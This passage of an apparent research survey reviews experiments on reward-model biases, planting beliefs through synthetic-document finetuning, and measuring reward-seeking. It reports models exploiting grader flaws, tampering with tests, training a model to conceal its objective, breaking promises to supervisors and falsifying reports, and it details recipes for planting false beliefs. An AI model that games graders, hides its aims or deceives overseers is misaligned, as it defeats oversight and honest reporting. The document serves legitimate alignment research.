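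In the main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, with Skywork-Llama 8B as the reward model and a penalty for each token in the response. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

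Fein's audit had found that hedging lowered this reward model's accuracy by 27 points, one of the largest effects in the study. Yet training against the model made the policy more confident only when the researchers also penalised length. A strong bias on matched pairs therefore does not guarantee that a policy will move towards it.

The odds formula shows how a length penalty can make confident answers more common without changing the reward for confidence. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are long, and 20% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones are confident. The reward model adds 0.2 for confidence and 0.3 for length, the answers' rewards are otherwise equal, and $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the rates at the optimum.

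| | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 40% |
| Both bonuses | 90% | 67% |
| Length bonus removed | 32% | 83% |
| Length penalty of 0.3 instead | 2% | 91% |

The length bonus had been reducing confidence, because long answers were less often confident. If length and confidence had been unrelated in the starting policy, 83% of answers would have been confident in all three trained cases. So with separate bonuses, substitution at the optimum requires the features to be correlated. GRPO can cause substitution in another way, because removing a bonus that caused much of the spread in a group's rewards gives every remaining difference more weight.

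Lamparth's experiment doesn't show which mechanism raised confidence. Hedges also add words, so a length penalty may lead the policy to drop them even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. Repeating the run with Fein's hedging correction would test this. If confidence still rose by the same amount, the reward model's preference for direct answers would not be the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by what happens to true quality and to other irrelevant features.

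| True quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No benefit | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every test response is known, because the corrected policy may write responses that the test set doesn't contain. Two corrected reward models can give the same scores on the whole test set but different scores to those new responses, so one leads to a better policy and the other to a worse one. The team reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none had enough published evidence to confirm success, though this doesn't mean that the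 corrections failed.

### What substitution means for a single planted bias

Removing a planted bonus leaves the judge's natural biases in place, and the policy may move towards them. The arm without the bonus can therefore show more of another bad habit than the biased arm, as it does with confidence in the table above. An experimenter who measures only the planted feature would miss this and might also misread the clean reward, since the clean judge may reward the replacement habit. Measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user in both arms would catch the most likely replacements.

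Before training, the experimenter can also check whether the planted feature is correlated with these habits in the starting policy's responses to each prompt. If it is uncorrelated, it should spread without changing the habits much, which makes the result easier to interpret. A correlated feature makes the result harder to interpret but is closer to what happens with natural biases.

An experiment meant to test a correction needs at least two planted biases. With only one, the experimenter can see whether the correction removes it but learns little about which features training favors next. If two correlated features each carry a known bonus, the experimenter can correct one and measure the other. The odds formula predicts how much the second feature should increase if the correction only removed the first bonus. A larger increase would suggest that the correction also changed something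 else.

### Controls for studies with natural biases

These controls recover some of what the experimenter loses by not having planted the error.

1. Measure the bias before training, both on matched pairs and on the policy's own outputs. Zhou multiplies the judge's pass rate on wrong answers by the share of answers that are wrong, and finds that this product ranks settings by how large the gap becomes. His Qwen judge began by passing 65% of wrong answers. A Llama model that judged its own answers passed only 13%, and training widened its gap less.

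2. Keep a ground-truth check out of both the judge's prompt and the training reward. Zhou used exact answers, and for code he ran hidden tests. When he picked the judge's favourite out of 16 candidate programs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the test pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The share that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Where no exact check exists, the experimenter can use held-out human replies and blind comparisons, as Gandhi's team did.

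3. Score the outputs from before and after training with a judge from another family. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge passed in one of Zhou's runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma must all agree | 44% | 55% |

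The policy trained only on the first judge's verdicts, but its wrong answers became more convincing to all the judges. If a second judge's scores hold steady while the training judge's rise, the policy has probably learned to exploit a weakness specific to the training judge. If both rise, the answers may have improved or the judges may share a weakness, and only the ground-truth check can show which.

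4. Run the same training with a reward that lacks the error. When Zhou rewarded exact matches, the judge's pass rate did not rise beyond the gain in accuracy, which itself rose by about 3 points. On problems with a single checkable answer, the original judge can also provide a nearly clean reward. Zhou had it solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accept only a match. It then passed none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. This works only if the judge can solve the problems. On the programming tasks, making a 1.7-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first made the gap slightly worse.

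5. Use enough seeds to see runs that fail. Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as policy and judge, and the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs. In the other two it didn't rise.

6. Test a correction on the outputs of trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting policies, with best-of-n sampling or full training, and a report of changes in length, confidence and agreement alongside accuracy.

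## Teaching a model fictional reward-model biases through synthetic documents

A model may already know about some biases of real raters from its pretraining text. An experimenter can avoid this by inventing biases and training the model on synthetic documents that attribute them to its grader. For example, news stories and research papers might state that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Because the preference is made up, a model that starts adding chocolate to hummus can't have learned to do so from earlier data.

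The experimenter can also invent dozens of biases, describe them all in the documents, and reward the model during training for exploiting most, but not all, of them. A model that has learned to do whatever graders reportedly like should start exploiting the held-out biases too, while one that has learned only the rewarded habits shouldn't change its behaviour on them.

### How synthetic documents change a model's beliefs

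Synthetic document finetuning is the technique for planting the claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They planted each false fact in four steps.

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, propose ideas for each kind, write the documents, and then criticise and revise them.
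3. Put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. The standard mixture was 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The researchers planted 24 facts that ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely this belief affected the model's answers, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and neither request mentioned the fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

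A system prompt that stated the fact persuasively also changed how the model did these tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. A model trained on documents mostly kept its beliefs, even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. For example, a model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

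The number of documents varies between studies. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained 25 models on one fact each, using a single pass through 10,000 documents. They also tried putting the facts in the system prompt and training on only 200 to 500 documents per fact, but the models abandoned those beliefs more easily when a user pushed back.

Invented biases suit the technique because the model has little knowledge that contradicts them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives evidence that this also matters for later training. Models that learn to cheat on tests in reinforcement learning often start to misbehave elsewhere, and Llama 3.3 70B seems to have learned a link between such cheating and general bad conduct in pretraining. To change that link, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented the cheating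 as a way for developers to find weaknesses. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests.

In interviews and debates, the model now described cheating favourably, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The four runs that started from this model ended with combined misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs that started from the ordinary model, with the flaws described in the prompt, ended between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents alone had raised the score, so part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning.

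The technique worked when the link was new. Another 19,000 documents described models that cheat as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave many more such answers than after the documents alone or the cheating alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on first.

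Jose and Stastny used one model and one training environment. They note that the split between new and existing links is a simplification. Some invented biases involve both. For example, the claim that reward models penalise advice to see a doctor is new to the model, but acting on it goes against a habit that the model's developers trained into it.

### The open replication, step by step

The fullest public account of an experiment with invented biases is *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), in which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt a model that Marks and colleagues had made earlier that year to test methods for uncovering hidden objectives. According to the replication, the original team trained a version of Claude Haiku on synthetic documents, then on example responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. Four groups then investigated the model.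 The replication used the same documents to train Llama 3.3 70B, but replaced the later stages with DPO, which is simpler to run.

The documents described 52 reward-model biases supposedly found by an Oxford study. In this fictional account, reward models give higher scores to responses with chocolate in every recipe, unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations or Python variables that break the language's naming conventions, and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor.

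1. Train on the documents. The replication left out the tag that the original team had put at the start of each document, so the model learned them as plain text.

2. Sample responses. The researchers took prompts from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and drew six responses to each. For four of them, a system prompt told the model to maximise its reward-model score, and the researchers wrote the opening of a private plan that committed it to exploiting the biases. The other two responses had neither. The researchers then deleted the plans and kept only the final answers.

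3. Score the responses. One language-model classifier listed the biases that were *applicable*, meaning that the response gave an opportunity to exploit them. Another listed the biases that the response had *applied*. The reward was the number of biases on both lists. If a recipe contained chocolate and called for "2.0 eggs", it could score 2.

4. Train on preference pairs. For each prompt, the researchers paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring ones and ran DPO on the pairs.

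5. Hold out five biases. This stage used 51 of the 52 biases, and the team removed any data in which one of the five was applicable or applied. The model had therefore read about all five, but no training pair was supposed to involve them. The 52nd bias was probably a penalty for admitting that training flaws affect a model's behaviour, which the team handled separately.

A final round of DPO trained the model to conceal its objective under questioning, and the rate of exploitation stayed about the same.

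The reward in step 3 counts only exploitation of the biases, not the quality of the answer, and the model was told to exploit them. More exploitation of the 46 trained biases is therefore the intended result of training. In the two-judge experiments by Wang's team, by contrast, a policy could earn most of its reward by answering well and had to discover the bonus on its own.

The researchers measured exploitation of five trained biases and the five held-out ones. For each bias, Claude wrote 100 prompts where exploiting it would be easy but clearly out of place, such as a request for a traditional Caesar dressing. A language-model judge decided whether each response exploited the bias. Because the prompts offered such obvious opportunities, the measured rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conversation.

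### What happened with the held-out biases

Preference training raised exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Supervised training, in which the model only learns to imitate the high-scoring responses, raised exploitation of the trained biases but lowered exploitation of the held-out ones below the level that the documents alone had produced. The researchers present the rates in charts without giving the figures, so the directions of these changes are clearer than their sizes.

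Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the filter in step 5 caused the drop. It relied on two classifiers, and judging whether a bias could have applied is probably harder than judging whether it was applied. Suppose a held-out bias could apply in 100 responses and the model applies it in 20. If the filter removes all 20 of those but only 70 of the other 80, the ten responses left in the training data never apply the bias. The rate falls from 20% to 0%, and a model that imitates the remaining responses learns to avoid the bias.

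Preference training is less sensitive to such leftovers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model applies the held-out bias when it has the chance, and suppose that this choice is independent of the rest of the response. Each response that doesn't apply the bias then contributes $\log(1-\rho)$ to its own log-probability. Supervised training on $n$ such responses adds the loss

$$-n\log(1-\rho),$$

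which is lowest at $\rho = 0$. DPO depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the term $\log(1-\rho)$ cancels out if neither response applies the held-out bias.

This explains why DPO needn't lower the rate, but not why the rate rose. The team proposes that the low-scoring responses usually exploited no biases, and that the contrast with the high-scoring ones taught the model a general rule to exploit whatever bias applies.

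The replication doesn't test either part of this explanation. An experimenter could test the first part by choosing held-out biases that apply only to easily recognised topics, such as recipes, and removing every prompt on those topics before sampling responses. If supervised training still lowered exploitation of the held-out biases, the filter would not be the cause.

The second part has another possible explanation, which is that preference training may have taught the model to add odd things to its answers in general, since many of the biases involve doing so. The replication compares the model with its own earlier stages, which shows that preference training caused the rise but not that the documents contributed to it. A useful control would be a second model trained on documents about only the other biases and then given the same preference training. If its use of the five held-out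 features rose just as much, the documents about those features would have played no role.

In one test, the team gave the model several news articles, one of which described a reward-model preference that the training documents had never mentioned, such as one for bullet points. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. In control versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that tries to satisfy graders in particular should follow the preference more often when it belongs to a reward model.

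Llama did so only slightly more than in the controls, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original Haiku model, the difference between reward models and other sources grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence that the model learned a general rule about reward models is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Llama, the open model that other researchers can use.

The researchers also examined the trained Llama with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, added a needless decimal place or encouraged users to vote, and also when it read the documents about the biases. This is consistent with one mechanism producing many of the habits. But in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning is uncertain.

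The replication tests whether a model rewarded for acting on some claims about its grader generalises to acting on others. The rise on the five held-out biases suggests that it does, at least when the training covers 46 similar biases and the opportunity to exploit a bias is obvious. Because this model was trained to exploit its grader, the replication does not show whether ordinary training would lead a model to do so.

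### Documents about the model's own conduct

The replication combined documents with a reward for exploitation, while an earlier study tested the effect of documents alone. Hu, Wright and colleagues (January 2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, wrote two sets of documents about Claude, neither of which contained examples of exploitation. They claimed in one set that Claude always exploits flaws in its reward, and in the other that it never does. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the claim from the effect of reading about reward hacking.

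The researchers trained several pretrained models of different sizes on each set. The first set had 149.9 million tokens and the second had 92.3 million. They then gave the models generated tasks that encouraged shortcuts, such as writing a glowing review of a flawed phone. A classifier checked whether each response exploited the task and whether the model's private reasoning mentioned maximising reward. The table shows results for the largest model in the series and for a separate Haiku model.

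| | Before documents | After "always exploits" | After "never exploits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting responses, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Exploiting responses, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The first set of documents nearly doubled the rate of exploitation without any reward for it. However, one model in the series showed no increase after the first set, and the smallest showed no decrease after the second. The classifier's criteria were loose. One was whether a description used pretentious language, which an honest response might also contain, so the initial rate of about 4% probably included some responses that weren't exploitation.

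The second set of documents made the largest model reason more about reward but exploit it less. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of these documents stated that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. Counting how often a model mentions reward is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its behavior.

These documents described the model's character as well as its grader. A model that has read that Claude always exploits flaws may exploit them because it expects reward, or because it is imitating the Claude in the documents. The 52 invented biases avoid some of this ambiguity because they are mainly claims about what graders prefer. They may not avoid all of it, since the replication's model, when questioned before the concealment training, called its odd number formatting "a common trait among many AI language models".

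Ordinary training removed much of the change. With minimal further training, the Haiku model trained on the "always exploits" documents tried to tamper with the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of attempts, against 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. After more realistic training, the rate fell to zero or nearly zero. Smaller effects remained in some versions, such as a slightly higher rate of exploitation on the generated tasks. The effects persisted more through reinforcement learning than through supervised training, probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which still reflect the documents.

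OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studied the effect of training models on documents about how AI systems behave. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the documents improved scores on tests that resembled them, but the gains disappeared on more realistic tests or after reasoning training. An experimenter who trains on documents and then runs several more stages of training should therefore measure the belief the documents taught again just before the final test.

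However, a change that seems to have disappeared may still affect later training. In another experiment, Hu's team gave supervised training to models that had read the documents, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. The team then trained the models in a small reinforcement-learning environment that rewarded both honest and exploiting solutions. Exploitation rose in every model, but reasoning about reward rose much more in the one that had read the "always exploits" documents.

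Training on so many synthetic documents also made the models less capable. They reached lower rewards in later training and wrote correct Python functions less often. Experiments with documents should therefore train the control arm on the same amount of synthetic text about an unrelated subject. A comparison with a model that had no document training would mix the effect of the claim with this loss of ability.

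### Documents about flaws in the training environment

Researchers can also train a model on documents that describe a real weakness in its grader, then use reinforcement learning to see whether it uses that information. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom did this at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce an Anthropic study with open models. They generated about 70,000 documents on three ways a program can pass a flawed automatic test without solving the problem.

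The team trained four models on these documents for two passes, or about 150 million tokens. Two were Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. After a short stage of instruction training, the models did reinforcement learning on hard programming problems that contained the three flaws. The prompt didn't mention the flaws. An answer that passed the tests earned the main reward, even if it didn't solve the problem.

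Both Olmo models learned to exploit the flaws in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. Tests before reinforcement learning show that knowing about the flaws wasn't enough to make models exploit them regularly. When asked general questions about exploiting rewards, models that had read the documents named one of the specific flaws 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on the programming problems, without hints, they used a flaw only very rarely, and the original models never did.

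Reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model rarely tries an exploit, as the odds formula and the study of loophole exposure both imply. The models that relied on documents learned the exploit only after Golechha's team increased the variety of responses during training. When the prompt also described the flaws, all four models learned to exploit them. So the GPT-OSS models were able to exploit the flaws, and documents alone probably failed because the models hardly ever tried to.

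It is less clear why the two families differed. The Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not yet been through assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through all of OpenAI's. Either this earlier training or the model family itself could explain the difference. With only two runs per model, it would also be easy to miss a rate of exploitation well above zero in GPT-OSS.

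A later experiment had no such failures. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026; not the Hu team above) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on documents about the same kind of flaws, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 programming tasks. All four models learned to exploit the grader, though one did so later and less often than the others.

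Their design also measures exploitation more cleanly. A flawed evaluator supplied the reward and served as the proxy. A strict evaluator, which none of the known exploits could fool, served as the clean reward and checked the same programs without affecting training. The researchers counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed evaluator and failed the strict one. This excludes programs that contain an exploit but would have passed without it.

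All four models had read about the same three flaws, but two mostly used one flaw and another mostly used a different one, so the documents did not determine which flaw a model would use. The models' written reasoning left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for the other two. An experimenter therefore can't use the reasoning alone to check whether a belief from the documents led to the exploit.

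Synthetic documents may matter most by making a rare exploit common enough for training to reinforce. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that models trained on coding tasks with flawed checks learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between results on the flawed and secure checks grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

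Unlike the 52 invented biases, the flaws in these environment studies are real, and the original models could already name them occasionally. The documents may therefore have strengthened existing knowledge instead of teaching something new. However, the reward in these studies comes from an actual grader, and the model isn't told to exploit it. In the replication, the biases are certainly new to the model, but the model was directly taught to exploit them.

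An experimenter could describe an invented preference in documents, build a grader that really has it, and run reinforcement learning without instructing the model to exploit anything. They would need to measure separately how often the model can state the preference, how often it acts on it before any reward, and how often it acts on it after training. If the model almost never acts on the preference before any reward, a failure to exploit it would be weak evidence of what the model believes.

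## Testing whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards

Suppose a model reads in synthetic documents that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops, and then writes more comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader. It may instead be trying to please users, having inferred that they want comprehensions because graders usually reward what users like. Or simply reading about the style may have made the model more likely to use it. The bias rate rises in all three cases, so the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

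In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) describe a problem they call *belief transfer*. They trained three models, each to please a different authority, and then trained them on documents about one authority's preferred coding style. The models' style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the regulation, and wrote comprehensions.

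### Reward-seeking and exploiting a flaw

The team defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor of a released model. In one test, a user asked a copy of OpenAI's o3 model saved late in training for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

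Reward-seeking is different from exploiting a particular flaw. A model can learn to mark hard tests as skipped because this has earned reward, without representing a grader. A model that behaves well only because it believes graders reward good behaviour is reward-seeking, although it exploits nothing. While the grader rewards what the developers want, this model acts just like one that has adopted the developers' aims. The two behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

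A model's written reasoning gives only partial evidence of whether it is trying to satisfy a grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy one in 39–42%, so their reasoning probably left some of these actions unexplained. A mention of a grader doesn't show that it influenced the answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaviour, uses a judge that records separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or expresses suspicion of a test.

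### Two copies with opposite documents

*Contrastive synthetic document finetuning* trains two copies of the same model on documents in which the grader's preferences conflict with another authority's. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with prompts that mention no preferences.

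For a feature $f$ and its alternative $\neg f$, the *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of programs with feature $f$ from the copy that has read that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers $\neg f$. The rates in this table are invented to show how the gap works.

| Invented model | Comprehensions if grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if grader prefers loops and users prefer them | Grader gap |
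|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Mostly follows users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Only has the style in mind | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The gap in percentage points can be small when a rate is near 0% or 100%, because the rate has little room to move, so the researchers also calculate the gap in log-odds. In the table's top row, the odds of a comprehension are 3.5 times as high when the grader prefers them, a gap of 1.25 in log-odds. Rates of 98% and 90% would differ by only 8 points, but the odds would be 5.4 times as high, a gap of 1.69 in log-odds. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would make the log-odds infinite, so the team adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

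Let $c$ be the model's usual log-odds of using the feature. Suppose the grader's preference shifts this by $g$ in the direction the grader prefers, and the other authority's preference shifts it by $d$ in the opposite direction. The two copies end at $c + g - d$ and $c - g + d$, so the gap is $2(g - d)$. The usual tendency cancels out, as does any extra attention to the style that both copies share. The gap measures only how much more strongly the model follows the grader than the other authority, so a model that follows both equally has a gap of zero.

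### The authorities and their documents

The researchers used three pairs of coding styles that don't affect whether a program is correct: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and handling errors by catching them and carrying on or by stopping at once. The authorities were OpenAI's automatic code grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The researchers included EU law as a control and expected it to have little influence.

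The researchers wrote 24 sets of about 4,600 documents, one for each combination of authority and style. They trained each copy of a model on two opposing sets, which total about 20 million tokens. In one document, the writer of a screencast script claims that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of quality checks. In another, a speaker at a company meeting reports that OpenAI's chief executive considers double quotes a commitment.

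The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so they contain no behavior to imitate, unlike the documents about Claude that Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote. The team also left out the opening tags and ordinary web pages that Slocum's team used. Models trained with the original method could state the planted preference when asked but often didn't use it in programming tasks.

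Leaving these out can help a model notice that a belief was planted. The team scanned about 80,000 responses for written doubts, and people checked the most suspicious cases. They found one response in which the model considered that the information might be false. The scan could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3 on capabilities, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. They then ran 14 programming tests, ten of which involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they looked only at the style of the code.

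Averaged over the styles and tests, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest (estimated probability 1.000 in each case). *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes the gaps between the other authorities as small and comparatively flat. The gap between users and EU law probably grew as well (probability 0.980), but by much less.

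On short Python tasks and on a test that involves breaking a promise, the probability that the grader gap grew against every authority was at least 0.99 in each case. On the programming tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that it grew against users was 0.171, so that gap more likely shrank.

These probabilities account for the limited number of responses but not for differences between training runs, because each rate comes from one finetuned copy. As a separate check, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model on resampled documents. The copies' rates differed by at most 4 points at the end of training and 6 points at an earlier stage. But any two document sets shared more than 80% of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more.

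In the simple model, the grader gap can grow because the grader's influence $g$ rises or because the other authority's influence $d$ falls. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't show which happened, since the influence of users, leadership and the fictional EU law could have fallen by similar amounts. That is unlikely if the EU law had almost no influence to begin with, because its influence could then hardly fall.

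The late checkpoint's reasoning also mentioned the planted preferences more often, in about 11% of the longest fifth of its traces on the ten ethical tests, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the probability that the grader gap grew was still at least 0.997 against each authority. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten tests. All the checkpoints could say what the grader preferred when asked directly, so the late one had not simply learned more from the documents.

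During the programming tasks, the checkpoints wrote mostly about the grader's preference and rarely about the other authority's. This weakens the contrast, because a model that recalls the grader's preference but not that users want the opposite may again infer that users share it. Graders may also be more closely associated with code than users or company leaders are. The researchers suggest testing the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but have not run that experiment.

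### When honesty depends on the grader

The team ran a similar experiment on honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a task but must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

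| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the copy that read that the grader rewards honesty and became much more honest. This may be because the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finishing the task. The experiment doesn't show that learning this makes a model less honest.

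At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises far less often than the original model. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so document training affected more than the belief it was meant to plant.

In Log Falsification, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap there was also small early and large late. But the honesty experiment compared only the grader and the leadership, with no pair such as users and leadership, so it can't show that the growing sensitivity is specific to the grader. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, so the model probably recalled the planted beliefs more easily there than it would in an unfamiliar task.

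### Checks on models with known preferences

Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 is, so the researchers tested the method on the three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each one, they gave gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, tasks in which these authorities disagreed, instructed it to serve one of them, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own aim, and finetuned a copy of the model on the result.

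On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three tests, the user-pleasing model was an exception and leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the user-pleasing model had learned its preference least reliably. Training still moved its gap towards users on all four tests, so comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is more informative than looking at the sign of a single gap.

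The team also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to produce versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 (another open model) that cheated on unit tests. The table gives the average gap between the grader and the three other authorities for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before training that taught it to cheat | After that training |
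|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more explicitly, which is consistent with Kimi's weaker response. The planted documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the larger gaps suggest that learning to cheat made the models more responsive to graders in general. Kimi might also respond less because the documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, though this wouldn't explain why its gap grew.

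### Why the prompt is not enough

The team also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far less work than training on documents. This worked when the prompt also ordered the model to please a particular authority. Without that order, both o3 checkpoints still favoured the grader, but the early checkpoint often did so by a wider margin than the late one. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking in two, the late one in two, and they tied in one.

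Models can recognise a stated conflict as a test. When the user's message contained the preferences, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding a short line that looked like a test label changed the gaps to −9 and −5. In one transcript, the model considered whether the grader's preference was a trap.

The researchers conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints. Part of their argument is circular, because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training and treated the prompts' failure to show this growth as a flaw in the prompts. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its prompt-based gaps. The tests on models with known preferences are better evidence for the document method than its agreement with the researchers' expectation.

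### What the gap leaves uncertain

Document training changes the model, so the results may not apply to the original. The three models trained to please one authority chose that authority's option in 67–72% of test cases before document training and 37–46% afterwards. Redwood's gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit the test files. After document training, it did so 2% of the time, no more often than the ordinary model, though it still passed an impossible test more often than that model (39% against 16%). The researchers did not compare the models before and after document training on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

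A gap of zero on a new model would also be hard to interpret. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result could mean either that the model doesn't follow its grader or that it didn't learn what was in the documents. Running the same recipe on a model with a known preference would help distinguish the two, though success there doesn't guarantee that a different model will learn from the documents.

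The o3 results come from one training run, and outsiders can't repeat them because the checkpoints are internal to OpenAI. The researchers have released the documents, so others can repeat the work on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

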